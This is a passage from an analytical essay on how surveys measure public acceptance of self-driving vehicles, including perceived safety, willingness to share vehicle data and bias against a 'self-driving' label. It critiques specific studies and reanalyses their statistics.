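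Two items about danger were almost unrelated to general acceptance. The statement that there will always be accidents, even with driverless vehicles, had a loading of −0.09, and discomfort with entrusting a family member's safety to a driverless vehicle had one of −0.13. General acceptance therefore explains less than 2% of the variance in either item. About 80% of respondents agreed that accidents would always happen, yet 90% thought they would enjoy a ride.

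Feeling and belief conflict more directly in another pair of answers. About 61% agreed that they would trust the vehicle's driving skills more than their own, and 62% agreed that they would feel uncomfortable entrusting a relative's safety to it, so at least 23% agreed with both. Some of these people may have agreed with nearly everything. That habit also pulls the loadings of negative statements towards zero, so danger and liking are probably less separate than the loadings suggest.

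That 61% is far higher than the 8% of Americans in YouGov's 2026 survey who thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than a car they drove themselves. The 2015 respondents were mostly young men who did online tasks for pay. They only had to agree with a statement about an imaginary shuttle, while YouGov's respondents had to choose between two present-day cars.

### General acceptance and national income

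Across the 43 countries with at least 25 respondents, average general acceptance tended to be lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.48 between acceptance and GDP per person. With so few countries, this estimate is imprecise (95% interval roughly −0.2 to −0.7). It is also based on country averages, so it can't show whether richer individuals are less accepting. Within countries, people with higher incomes were very slightly more accepting (correlation 0.06).

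Countries with higher rates of road deaths had higher scores (a correlation of 0.56), so the technology may have more appeal where ordinary traffic is deadlier. The samples could also explain part of the pattern, because people who do paid tasks in English are a more unusual group in Bangladesh than in Canada, and the samples from poorer countries contained more men.

The general acceptance score does not measure perceived safety, so the correlation does not show that people in rich countries think the vehicles are more dangerous. Nordhoff and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people in richer and poorer countries were equally concerned about the safety of fully automated cars.

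### One factor or several

De Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, argued that most survey items in this field measure the same thing. They analyzed 41 items answered by 18,590 people in 17 countries, from samples meant to match each population by age and gender. The items concerned cars that drive themselves only under limited conditions, such as on highways, and can ask the driver to take over at any time. A single factor explained 54.6% of the variance, and no other explained more than 4.0%. Feeling safe had a loading of 0.81 on this factor, close to the loadings for trusting the car for everyday travel (0.82), expecting to enjoy it (0.83) and feeling comfortable giving it control (0.80).

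Another solution, with six factors, included one called "perceived safety and trust". Its items included feeling relaxed and feeling comfortable, so even six factors did not separate safety from comfort. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.82 with scores on a factor made up largely of fun and usefulness. If both scores had a reliability of 0.90, the true correlation would be 0.91.

The strongest reason for doubt is that De Winter and Nordhoff removed four items about concerns before the analysis, including worry about the car's general safety and about accidents caused by malfunctions. These items correlated only weakly with the rest and would have formed a factor of their own. De Winter and Nordhoff suspect that the negative wording was responsible. But these items are also among the closest in the questionnaire to measuring beliefs about crashes, and they may have stood apart because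 a person can like a car and still worry that it will fail. Rewriting half of them as positive statements would help show which explanation is right.

Careless answering accounts for some of the single factor, because respondents who tick "agree" for every item make all the items correlate with one another. The factor explained 60.0% of the variance among people who finished in under 10 minutes, but it still explained 48.6% among those who took more than 20, who were presumably the most careful.

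Respondents may also blur the distinctions because they had no experience with such a car, which nobody could yet buy. De Winter and Nordhoff found correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 in their own data, while a review of research on other technologies reported correlations of 0.28 to 0.60 for similar constructs. They suggest that the correlations may be weaker when people rate a real product they have already encountered. The Berlin shuttle riders are weak evidence against this, since their answers did not fall into the expected groups even though they had just taken a ride.

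Perceived safety is also closely associated with trust among experienced users of driver assistance. In a 2021 survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, which Toyota helped to fund and which recruited many Tesla owners and Toyota employees, the standardized coefficient between the two was 0.69. Nordhoff and colleagues treated trust as a result of perceived safety, while some earlier researchers treated perceived safety as a result of trust. A correlation from a single survey is consistent with either interpretation.

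They used a common rule to test whether the constructs were distinct. The correlation between two constructs must be lower than the square root of the average share of variance that each explains in its own items. If that share is 50%, the usual minimum, the correlation must be below 0.71. A correlation of 0.82 would pass only if each construct explained more than 67% of the variance in its items on average.

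The Norwegian study *Simplifying acceptance* (Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker, 2024) asked 1,902 people about a small self-driving bus that passengers would order by app and share with strangers. It used half of the sample to find a structure in 24 items and the other half to check it. The results supported the general factor but also showed three smaller ones, for security around other people, sociability and attractiveness. Trust and usefulness alone explained over 70% of the variance in intention to use the bus. But perceived safety from other passengers was partly separate from general liking of the bus, which matters to an operator deciding whether to put staff on board at night.

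Aasvik and colleagues also cite three studies that found more than one factor of acceptance, and other researchers still treat the constructs as separate. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses the same questionnaire as de Winter and Nordhoff, with five constructs that predict the intention to use a car. It groups the items as earlier work did, so its five constructs are not new evidence that people distinguish between them.

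Even if a single factor explained all the answers, pollsters could not swap one item for another, because factor analysis works with correlations, which don't depend on the items' averages. If everybody rated a vehicle's safety exactly one point below its usefulness, the two items would correlate perfectly, but safety would still score lower in a poll. The 29%, 21% and 7% in YouGov's survey could all come from one general attitude. One score may be enough to study who likes self-driving vehicles, but an estimate of how many people think they are safe depends on the exact question.

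### A safety item that measures patience

A construct's label can hide a survey item that measures it poorly. Soto, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2023), in *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation*, used data on 3,723 people from the 2019 California Vehicle Survey to explain why some would rather own a self-driving vehicle than use a shared one. Their model includes "perceived safety of other road users", measured only by respondents' ratings of a statement about accepting a longer trip so that a self-driving vehicle could go slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians or cyclists.

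People could agree with this statement about a slower ride whether or not they think the vehicle is safe. One person might expect it to hit pedestrians at normal speed. Another might think it perfectly safe but rarely be in a hurry, and a third might want all traffic to slow down, whoever is driving. Someone who is sure that the vehicle will spot every cyclist might see no point in a slower ride and disagree. In the model, that person gets a low score for perceived safety, and the one who expects collisions gets a high score.

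The statement measures willingness to give up time for other people's safety, which is closer to a demand than to a feeling or a belief. Answers also depend on how much a respondent values time. Soto and colleagues were right that most research neglects people outside the vehicle, but testing their hypothesis that perceived safety makes people prefer owning a vehicle to sharing one requires a different item. A better start would be to ask "How safe would you feel crossing the street in front of a self-driving vehicle?" and use the same question about a human driver as a baseline.

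### What pedestrians do

In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested how people behave around a car that seems to have no driver. They disguised the driver as an empty car seat and studied 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out, which would unsettle anyone even if they could see a driver.

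*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), by Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues, is a more controlled test. On a closed road, 24 participants met a car whose apparent driver sometimes read a newspaper while a passenger steered with a joystick. In some trials the car also had "self-driving" signs. The team measured the smallest gap in front of the car at which each participant would still start to cross. Neither this gap nor reported stress differed significantly between the apparently self-driving car and an ordinary one. In a questionnaire afterwards, however, most participants said the car's appearance had influenced them.

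This could mean that people misjudge their own behavior, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. With 24 participants, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and about half the participants never thought the car had driven itself. If the belief made the other half wait for a gap that was one second longer, the average difference across all participants would be half a second.

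Pedestrians do change some of their behavior when a car appears to have no driver. In the Netherlands, Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) studied 130 pedestrians using a car with a hidden driver. Groups looked at this car for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at a normal car for less time than people walking alone did. A long look may be a sign of fear, but it may just as well be a sign of curiosity.

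In a YouGov survey, 62% of Americans said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians among driverless cars. These studies don't contradict that finding, because people cross streets every day while uneasy. They need to reach the other side and expect cars to stop. Researchers have separately tested whether the label "self-driving" alone changes a rating, by relabelling the same video of a vehicle.

### Crash records and ratings

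Waymo reports that its vehicles have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance in the US cities where it operates. This is the company's own figure, and it covers only its own vehicles. Comparing deaths precisely takes far more driving, because US traffic has only a little more than one death per 100 million miles.

In a YouGov survey, only 7% of Americans said that riding in a driverless car is currently safer than riding in a car with an average driver. Even if the other respondents are wrong about safety, the survey may have recorded their beliefs accurately. It would be a survey error if their answers differed from their beliefs, for example because they misread the question.

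The belief may be less mistaken than it looks. YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not a Waymo, and 59% of respondents said there were no driverless taxis in their city or town. Someone in a snowy rural county may reasonably doubt that a safety record from selected cities would apply there.

Crash records have even less bearing on answers about how people feel in self-driving vehicles or how safe they think the vehicles should be. A frightened passenger who reports fear in a robotaxi is answering correctly, however rarely the vehicle crashes. Someone who thinks companies should deploy self-driving vehicles only if they cause 99% fewer injuries than human drivers can accept Waymo's figure and still say the vehicles are not safe enough.

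## Willingness to share data

The question "Would you share data from a self-driving vehicle?" doesn't specify whose data would be shared, what they contain, who would receive them, for what purpose, or what the person would get in return. A passenger may want an ambulance crew to know where the vehicle crashed but not want an advertiser to know where it went on Sunday morning. Respondents fill in the missing details themselves, so two people who both tick "yes" may have agreed to different things.

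### Whose data

A robotaxi company holds vehicle data such as speeds and sudden stops, records of passengers' trips, and footage of people on the street. Passengers can refuse to ride, but pedestrians can't choose whether the cameras film them. The company also controls the vehicle data unless a law requires it to hand the data over.

One item in the Pittsburgh surveys concerned a law under which companies would give data to the authorities. Respondents could support it without being willing to share their own data. Someone may want Waymo to report every crash, for example, but refuse to let it keep a record of their trips.

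Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues (2024) surveyed 317 people in the UK through Prolific about data recorders in self-driving vehicles for *I can do anything with my AV data*. They concluded that road users will compromise on privacy if the data make vehicles safer. But most of their survey items were about rules for everyone. For instance, 95% agreed that the vehicles should be able to record data for insurers' accident investigations, which even someone who never expects to ride in one can support.

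In two other items, which came closer to personal consent, 80% of respondents would not be happy to travel in a car that could record conversations at any time, but 64% would be happy if it did so only at their request. More respondents would be comfortable cycling near a self-driving vehicle with a video recorder (66%) than riding in one (48%).

Only 27% of respondents agreed that third parties could have a vehicle's data for advertising if the driver consented. The share rose to 66% when the data was anonymized and aggregated. The 27% would allow drivers to consent, but some of them would presumably refuse to share their own data.

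Cai and Xiong (2022), in *Effects of Knowledge and Experience on Privacy Decision-Making*, found that American vehicle owners were less willing to share data about themselves than data about other people on the road. Purpose may account for part of the difference, because images of cyclists and other vehicles helped the car avoid collisions, while recordings of the owner's voice enabled voice commands.

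People on the road may not want to share identifiable data. For *Self-driving cars and data collection*, Bloom, Tan and colleagues (2017) at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 302 residents of cities with and without Uber's self-driving cars. Of these, 54% said they would spend more than five minutes on an online system to opt out of identifiable data collection.

### Recipients and purposes

People give different answers about the same recipient when the purpose changes. In the UK survey, 94% agreed that the police should use a vehicle's data after an incident involving it, and 75% agreed for unrelated crimes. Thirty-four percent thought manufacturers should have all the data, including personal data, to improve their vehicles, while 85% thought they should have only anonymized data for this. Most respondents (74%) opposed commercial uses such as advertising.

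Pattinson and colleagues also asked who should have access to all of a vehicle's data. Support was 87% for the police, 58% for the manufacturer, and lower for government bodies. Many of the 42% who did not support access for manufacturers may have had no opinion, since respondents could answer "neither agree nor disagree", and 27% did so when asked about local authorities. Pattinson and colleagues instead interpret the 42% as people who think manufacturers should not have access.

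In Germany, Brell, Biermann and colleagues (*Conditional Privacy*) asked separately who should receive the data, who should decide and what the data should be used for. They interviewed seven people, then analyzed questionnaires from 100 others recruited around a university and in online forums. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents' average agreement with sharing data was 3.43 for police and emergency services, 1.50 for insurers and 1.17 for the vehicle manufacturer.

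Purpose affected willingness to share data even when both uses involved the police. Reporting the respondent's own accidents to police and rescue services averaged 4.07, while letting the police immobilize the vehicle in an emergency averaged 3.06. Among recipients, the respondent's own car rated highest, at 3.52. Many people wouldn't consider data shared if they stay in the car, so respondents may have preferred not to share at all.

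Support for sharing data with insurers was much higher in the UK survey, where 73% supported giving them access to all of a vehicle's data. This could be a national difference, but the UK questionnaire was largely about accidents, so respondents probably thought of insurers using the data to settle claims, while the Germans may have thought of insurers using it to raise their premiums.

People who like self-driving vehicles are more willing to share data with most recipients. The 37 German respondents who were willing to use one regularly gave an average rating of 3.51 to sharing data with their own car and nearby cars, compared with 2.17 among the other 63. For insurers, the averages were almost identical (1.51 and 1.49), so people's general attitude toward the vehicles, which accounts for many answers about comfort and safety, would not help predict their willingness to share with insurers.

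People can support recording data and still worry about it. Among UK respondents, 75% thought recorders would make vehicles safer and 70% thought they might threaten privacy, so at least 45% thought both.

### A price in euros

Agreement scales make it easy to approve of everything, because agreeing with one statement doesn't limit the answer to the next. In a choice experiment, respondents have to weigh the details against each other. de Jong (2019), in *Road-user participation in vehicle-data sharing systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, made twelve offers to 98 Dutch drivers. In each, the government would collect data from the driver's car to manage traffic, and the driver could accept or refuse. The offers varied in what the car recorded, who else received the data, whether the driver could switch the recording off, and how much the driver would be paid (€0, €20,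 €40 or €60 a month).

The analysis assumes that every feature adds to or subtracts from an offer's total value V, and that the chance of a yes rises with V:

V = constant + sum of the values of the features + (value of one euro × monthly payment)

chance of a yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−V)

The researcher finds the values that best fit the drivers' answers, then converts each one to money:

price of a feature = −(value of the feature ÷ value of one euro)

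If sharing with some recipient lowers V by 2 and each euro raises it by 0.02, for example, it takes €100 a month to make up for the sharing. de Jong obtained these prices:

| Feature | Monthly payment needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| Sharing with third parties, such as companies | €124.14 |
| Recording trips under a personal account | €33.55 |
| Measuring acceleration and braking | €12.67 |
| Counting passing vehicles | €1.95 |
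| A switch to turn recording off | −€13.06 |
| Sharing with emergency services | −€15.69 |
| Sharing with researchers | −€19.26 |

A negative price means the feature made the offer more attractive. Drivers would have accepted about €16 less a month if emergency services also received the data.

Two of the offers can be used to check these prices. Both shared data with emergency services, researchers and third parties, and both had an off switch. One paid nothing, while the other paid €60 but also used a personal account, measured acceleration and counted passing vehicles. At the table's prices, those three features offset €48 of the payment, so the paid offer should have been slightly more popular, but 39 of the 98 drivers accepted each. With so few drivers, a gap this small between prediction and result is unsurprising.

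The €124 is much less certain. No driver was offered more than €60, so the figure is extrapolated from the model. Even at €60, no more than 46% accepted an offer that included sharing data with third parties, while a majority accepted every offer without it, including one that paid nothing. Drivers also weren't told who the third parties were or why they wanted the data. De Jong included this as a worst case and notes that sharing identifiable data in this way would be incompatible with EU data protection law. A named parking company that wanted to know only where its customers parked might have needed to pay far less.

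The favorable price for researchers may reflect who the respondents were. De Jong recruited them through personal contacts and at places that included two universities, and 83% had higher education, compared with 23% of the Dutch population. For the emergency services, the survey promised that the police wouldn't use the data to issue speeding tickets. Without that promise, the price for the emergency services might have been positive.

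The offers also concerned cars that people drive themselves. A record of hard braking reveals something about a driver but little about a robotaxi passenger, so passengers may care less about it. A record of where the vehicle went reveals as much about a passenger as about a driver.

The order of the offers may also have changed the answers. Drivers who saw the three unpaid offers first accepted them 47% of the time, compared with 33% for drivers who saw them mixed with paid ones. People may resent giving away data that someone has just offered to buy. The difference is statistically significant in de Jong's test (p = 0.02), but the test treats each driver's three answers as if they came from three different people. If a driver's answers had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 26% larger and the difference would no longer be significant.

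### What people would pay for privacy

Researchers can also ask the opposite question: how much would you pay to keep your location anonymous? The amounts needn't match those in a study like de Jong's, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Many people are also likely to answer zero, which makes the average misleading:

average payment = share who would pay × average amount among those who would

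If 60% of one group would pay $4 a month each for anonymity, 20% of another would pay $12, and everyone else would pay nothing, both groups average $2.40, although nobody offered that amount. A company selling anonymity at $10 a month might find customers only in the second group.

Ordinary regression fits one line through both the zeros and the positive amounts, and can predict negative payments. A hurdle model estimates separately whether people would pay anything and, among those who would, how much. A trait can therefore affect the two estimates differently. For instance, higher income might raise the amount without making people more likely to pay.

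Researchers still can't tell from the model why somebody answered zero. The person might not care who knows their location, might be unable to afford to pay, or might care a great deal but think nobody should have to buy privacy. A follow-up question about the reason would separate these cases. Without one, researchers might conclude that people who care a great deal about privacy place no value on it.

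### Telling respondents what data can reveal

Many respondents don't know what vehicles can record. In the UK survey, 80% knew that self-driving vehicles might record their location, but 62% didn't know they might record audio and video inside the vehicle, and 67% didn't know they might record which doors opened and which seats were in use.

Bloom and colleagues asked about secondary uses of data, such as identifying and tracking people, and found that respondents who thought these uses more likely were also more comfortable with them. Knowing about these uses may make people less anxious, or people who don't mind tracking may be readier to believe that it happens. Respondents who give high ratings to everything would also produce this result. An experiment that gives information to a randomly chosen group avoids the problem, because that group and the rest should otherwise be alike.

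Cai and Xiong (2023), in *Understand Users’ Privacy Perception and Decision of V2X Communication*, ran an experiment with 595 US vehicle owners on MTurk about self-driving vehicles that exchange data with other vehicles, road equipment and pedestrians. One group read about the privacy risks of sharing data, a second also read about the security risks of receiving data, and a control group read neither. All participants then rated their willingness to share data on a seven-point scale in four scenarios: entertainment and convenience, traffic management, road safety and autonomous driving.

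Both warnings made people less willing to share. In the statistical model, the privacy warning roughly halved the odds of an answer above any given point on the scale. For someone with a 50% chance of answering above that point in the entertainment scenario, the warning would lower the chance to about 34%. Changing the purpose from entertainment to road safety had a much larger effect and would raise the same 50% chance to about 91%.

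The privacy warning lowered people's ratings of the benefits of sharing data, but the warnings had no significant overall effect on ratings of the risks. The lower benefit ratings are puzzling because the privacy warning contained no information about benefits. It may have worsened people's opinion of the whole service or hinted at what the researchers expected. If so, part of the drop in willingness to share had little to do with what people learned about the risks.

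In a 2022 experiment, Cai and Xiong tested more directly what people learned. They recruited 600 MTurk workers and kept 381, who saw eight scenarios, four about safety or security and four about convenience. The control group only decided whether to share the data to use the service. A second group first ticked what else they thought someone could infer from the data, for example a person's mood from their playlist. A third group did the same and then saw the correct answers. At the end, all three groups decided whether to share body temperature, heart rate and similar data for their health, without any quiz or feedback.

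| Purpose | Control | Quiz only | Quiz with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Convenience | 60% | 56% | 57% |
| Health | 41% | 52% | 59% |

Feedback on the quiz reduced willingness to share data for safety or security by 12 points, while the smaller drop after the quiz alone was not statistically significant. The three groups hardly differed in their willingness to share data for convenience. People may already have thought about the risks of sharing data for conveniences such as a better playlist, whereas a safety feature may have seemed too important to question.

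In the health scenario, by contrast, people who had received feedback were 18 points more willing to share than the control group. Cai and Xiong suggest that these people may have come to expect a warning and taken its absence as a sign that the data were safe. They also suggest that feedback may have relieved some fears about sensitive data. People who had just learned that a voice recording can reveal illness may also have seen less extra harm in sharing their heart rate. All three explanations were proposed after the result was known, and the result comes from a single scenario that always came last.

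### Informed and uninformed answers

One argument for relying on informed answers is that a person who agrees to share "vehicle data" without knowing that the vehicle can record conversations hasn't agreed to share conversations. Under EU data protection law, consent to the use of personal data is valid only if it is informed. A politician who cites a survey as evidence of public consent likewise needs respondents who knew what they were agreeing to. On this view, the 88% in the UK control group is too high, and the 76% among informed respondents is closer to the truth.

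The argument for surveying people without first teaching them what can be inferred from their data is that hardly anyone learns this before riding in a robotaxi. Once researchers teach respondents something most people don't know, the sample no longer represents the public, and its answers may be a poor forecast of how many people will sign up.

Researchers must also choose what to tell respondents. The feedback in the 2022 experiment included claims that photos of a driver can reveal personality and photos of the road can reveal income. Two outside experts who judged the possible inferences agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Respondents learned what someone could infer from the data, not what a company would do with it. A description of encryption and automatic deletion would have been just as informative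 and might have moved the answers the other way.

The uninformed answer is a reasonable measure of current opinion but a poor measure of consent. The informed answer is better evidence of consent if the information covers both the risks and the safeguards of a particular service. Pollsters could give this information to a random half of their sample and publish the results for both halves. A large gap would suggest that opinion may change once people learn more.

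Even the control groups in these experiments knew more about the technology than the general public. In the 2023 study, everyone read an explanation of it and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 680 of the 1,204 people recruited passed and finished the survey. Some of those who failed were probably careless, but others may have found the technology hard to follow, as much of the public would.

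### The privacy paradox

Many people say they care about privacy but give their data away for a small benefit. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and some conclude that surveys of privacy attitudes are worthless because behavior shows what people really want.

A similar gap can appear within a single survey, even when it measures no actual behavior. In the 2022 experiment, participants' average agreement with a set of statements about privacy was around 4.4 out of 5, yet they agreed to share data in 69% of the scenarios. One statement was "A good privacy policy should have a clear and conspicuous disclosure". Someone can believe that and still let a car use its cameras to avoid a cyclist. Much of the paradox disappears when the general attitude and the particular decision are treated as measures of different things.

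Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation between privacy concern and refusal to share data. If the true correlation were 0.50 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the observed correlation would be 0.23, which a researcher could easily take as evidence that people don't act on their beliefs. In the Delft experiment, drivers with greater privacy concerns did accept fewer offers, and drivers with more trust in institutions accepted more, though these decisions too were hypothetical.

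People's behavior is also hard to interpret when they don't know what they have agreed to. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of using a misleading sign-up process to enroll drivers in a feature that tracked their driving, and of selling the data without proper consent. Enrollments obtained this way would reflect the design of the sign-up screen more than drivers' willingness to share data.

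People may also agree to share data for one purpose but object when it is used for another. De Jong mentions the public outcry after TomTom, a maker of navigation devices, sold the Dutch government traffic data that included drivers' speeds, and police used it to decide where to put speed cameras. A driver who shared their speed to help others avoid traffic jams and was then angry about the cameras had a consistent preference, but a yes-or-no record of whether they shared data would miss it.

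These results don't show that stated willingness predicts behavior. Cai and Xiong defend their use of imaginary scenarios by citing evidence that answers to such scenarios come close to real behavior, but that evidence comes from Swiss votes on citizenship applications, in which voters had no data to lose and no service to gain. The 54% who told Bloom and colleagues that they would spend more than five minutes opting out didn't have to fill in a form, and many people who intend to opt out never do.

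Car insurance seems to offer a better test, since some insurers give discounts to drivers who let them track their driving, but these choices don't depend only on privacy. Careful drivers can expect a bigger discount than reckless ones, so some drivers may refuse because they know they brake hard. Others may dislike being tracked but accept because they can't afford the full premium. To learn about privacy from these choices, a researcher would need to know what each driver expected to save. An insurer could remove part of the problem by offering a discount that didn't depend on how people drove, and could vary it at random to see how many more drivers accept for each extra dollar.

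## Prejudice for or against a vehicle without a driver

In warning about survey answers, Bedekar lists personal prejudice first. Here, prejudice means judging a vehicle by the label "self-driving" rather than by what it does. A person who watches a car stop for a pedestrian may think less of the stop on learning that a computer made it, which is prejudice against self-driving vehicles, or more of it, which is prejudice in their favor.

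Many negative answers aren't prejudiced in this sense. A person who distrusts a robotaxi in a blizzard after reading that its sensors struggle in heavy snow holds a reasonable prior belief that better evidence could change. A person who boycotts one robotaxi company because of how it treats its workers might be willing to ride with a competitor. A person who privately dreads the vehicles but ticks "comfortable" to avoid looking old-fashioned is misreporting their judgment, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Researchers can't separate these cases with an ordinary question about comfort. To isolate the effect of the label, they have to keep the vehicle's behavior the same and change only who people think is driving.

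### Eight clips with random labels

In *Autonomy bias* (2024), Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues did this with residents of British Columbia, Canada. Autonomy bias is their term for the difference in how a person rates the same vehicle behavior when told that a computer, not a human, is driving. In late 2021 they advertised an online survey on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisement didn't mention self-driving vehicles, because people with strong opinions about them might have been more likely to respond.

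Every participant watched the same eight clips, each 7 to 17 seconds long, of a pedestrian and a car meeting at a Vancouver crosswalk without traffic lights. As far as the team knew, humans were driving all the cars. For each participant, the survey described four randomly chosen cars as self-driving and the other four as regular vehicles.

*Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer account of the experiment, including the cover story. Participants read that the University of British Columbia had fitted several cars with self-driving equipment, that a driver was on board for emergencies, and that the cars had no markings. After each clip, they rated their agreement with four statements on sliders from −10 to 10. Two were "The pedestrian felt comfortable in this crossing" and "The risk of injury for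 the pedestrian in this crossing was low", and the other two were about whether the car yielded.

Of the 1,557 people who agreed to take part, 1,133 remained after the team removed those who dropped out, lived elsewhere, rushed through the clips or withdrew consent on learning of the deception. When asked directly, 102 of them said they hadn't believed the labels. The team kept 60 of these because they had earlier reported differences between the two kinds of car, and excluded the other 42, leaving 1,091. Keeping the 60 is debatable, since a person can notice differences between clips without believing the labels, but they are too few to change the averages much.

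About 70% of participants said they had noticed consistent differences between the self-driving and regular cars. The labels were random, but the two sets of four clips always differed in risk. The eight clips included three high-risk encounters, three moderate ones and two low-risk ones, so one set always had two high-risk clips and the other had one. Many participants may have seen real differences in driving and wrongly attributed them to whether the car drove itself, so the 70% figure doesn't prove prejudice. After the team revealed the deception, one participant accused it of using bad drivers as the self-driving cars, while another suspected it of picking good ones.

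### The average effect

These differences cancel out across participants, because about half of them rated each clip as self-driving and half as human-driven. In simplified form, the statistical model is

rating = effect of passing time + effect of the clip + person's general tendency + person's label effect + random error

Passing time is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The label effect applies only to clips that the person saw as self-driving. If someone rates those clips lower than the rest of the model predicts, their label effect is negative.

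The average label effect for comfort was −0.45 points on a scale 20 points long. Gill and colleagues converted it into time:

label effect in seconds = label effect in points ÷ points gained per extra second of passing time

The self-driving label lowered comfort ratings by 0.45 points, while an extra second raised them by 1.12 points. A car that people believe to be self-driving would therefore have to leave 0.40 seconds more (0.45 ÷ 1.12) to get the same comfort rating as a human-driven one. To get the same safety rating, it would have to leave 0.11 seconds more (0.20 ÷ 1.75). In earlier work by the same group, human-driven cars needed to leave 1.2 seconds more than bicycles for pedestrians to seem equally comfortable, about three times the label's effect on comfort.

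The average effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, at least for comfort. In a simpler model that assumes the label affects everyone equally, the effect on comfort was −0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to −0.24. The effect on safety was −0.25, with an interval from −0.47 to almost zero.

The figures in seconds are less certain than those in points. Each clip has only one passing time, so a model that also includes a separate effect for each clip can't distinguish that effect from the effect of passing time without a further assumption. The label effect in points doesn't depend on that assumption.

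### How much people really differ

Gill and colleagues also concluded that people differ widely. They classed 41% of the population as skeptics (a label effect on comfort of −1 second or lower), 34% as optimists (+1 second or higher), and 25% as neutral. They recommended that self-driving vehicles leave at least 3.7 seconds more than human drivers do, so that 85% of people would be as comfortable as they are with human-driven cars.

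But each person's score rests on only eight ratings. Someone who happened to dislike two of the "self-driving" clips for reasons unrelated to the label gets a negative score. Such errors largely cancel out in the average of 1,091 people, but they spread out the individual scores and make strong biases look more common than they are. The published results are enough to estimate by how much:

true variance = variance of the scores − average squared standard error

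The comfort scores have a standard deviation of 3.84 points, so their variance is 14.75. Their standard errors average 3.16 and have a standard deviation of 0.83, which makes the average squared standard error 3.16² + 0.83², or 10.67. Subtracting this from the variance leaves about 4.07, and the square root of that, 2.02 points or 1.80 seconds, is the estimated true spread. The reliability of the scores is 4.07 ÷ 14.75, or only 0.28.

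If the true label effects follow a normal distribution, 85% of people lie above a point 1.04 standard deviations below the average. The extra time needed is then 0.40 + 1.04 × 1.80, or about 2.3 seconds. The same correction lowers the figures for the other two ratings:

| Rating | Average label effect (seconds) | Reliability of individual scores | Extra seconds to satisfy 85%, published | Extra seconds to satisfy 85%, corrected |
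|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −0.40 | 0.28 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Safety | −0.11 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Adequate yielding | −0.25 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The sizes of the three groups would also change. With a true spread of 1.80 seconds, about 37% of people would be skeptics, 41% neutral and 22% optimists, so the neutral group would be the largest instead of the smallest. Random error alone could produce the published split. If every person had exactly the same label effect of −0.40 seconds, random error of this size would still sort them into roughly 42% skeptics, 27% neutrals and 32% optimists.

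People probably do differ somewhat in their bias. The comfort scores of 13.5% of participants differed significantly from zero, while chance would produce only about 5% if nobody were biased. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that eight ratings give little statistical power for individuals, which is partly why they defined the groups by a fixed threshold of one second, but the threshold doesn't remove the noise from the scores.

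The corrected figures are also rough, because they depend on accurate standard errors, the normal distribution and the conversion into seconds. Adding 2.3 seconds to a gap of two or three seconds also goes beyond the range tested, since no clip had a passing time above four seconds. Measuring individual bias with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 84 clips per person. For a company or regulator, the average of 0.40 seconds is a much safer guide than 3.7 seconds, because the larger figure is partly random error and a vehicle that waited that much longer at every crosswalk would hold up traffic.

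### Stated enthusiasm and the wish to look good

Before the clips, participants rated how anxious or enthusiastic they felt about the development of self-driving vehicles. Their ratings correlated with the label effect at only 0.1. Gill and colleagues interpreted the label effect as an implicit attitude, which people can't reliably report, and concluded that it is related to the stated attitude but distinct from it.

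Random error weakens this correlation too. If the enthusiasm item has a reliability of 0.60, which is a guess, the true correlation with the comfort scores is 0.1 ÷ √(0.28 × 0.60), or about 0.24. Because the published 0.1 is rounded, the result could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.37. The two measures still seem to be distinct, but their correlation is stronger than 0.1. They also cover different things, since a person can look forward to the technology and still judge a particular crossing harshly.

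Men said they were more enthusiastic than other participants but had more negative label effects. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may have overstated their enthusiasm because of social desirability, or that they expected more of the technology and judged it more harshly when it fell short. The finding is shaky because its p-value was 0.035 and gender was one of 14 traits in the model. If none of the 14 had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

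The sample as a whole shows little sign that people exaggerated their enthusiasm. If many participants had hidden their dislike, their stated attitudes should have looked more favorable than their ratings. Instead, anxious people outnumbered enthusiastic ones by 30% in the stated attitudes, whereas skeptics outnumbered optimists by only 20% in the ratings. The comparison is loose because the midpoints of the two measures may not correspond. Social desirability can also lead people to understate their enthusiasm, for example to show solidarity with taxi drivers.

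This problem can affect the clip ratings too. Participants knew from the instructions that half the clips would show regular vehicles for comparison, so anyone who wanted to seem fair could have rated both sets alike. Researchers could hide the comparison by showing each person only one label, but then they couldn't calculate a label effect for each person.

### From a lower rating to prejudice

The claim that the experiment found prejudice rests on four premises:

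1. People who rated a clip as self-driving saw the same footage as people who rated it as human-driven.
2. Chance decided who saw which label, so the two groups didn't differ systematically.
3. The average rating was lower under the self-driving label.
4. The label told people nothing relevant to what they were rating.

The experiment supports the first three premises well, and together they show that the label lowered the ratings. Calling the effect prejudice also requires the fourth premise, which the experiment didn't test.

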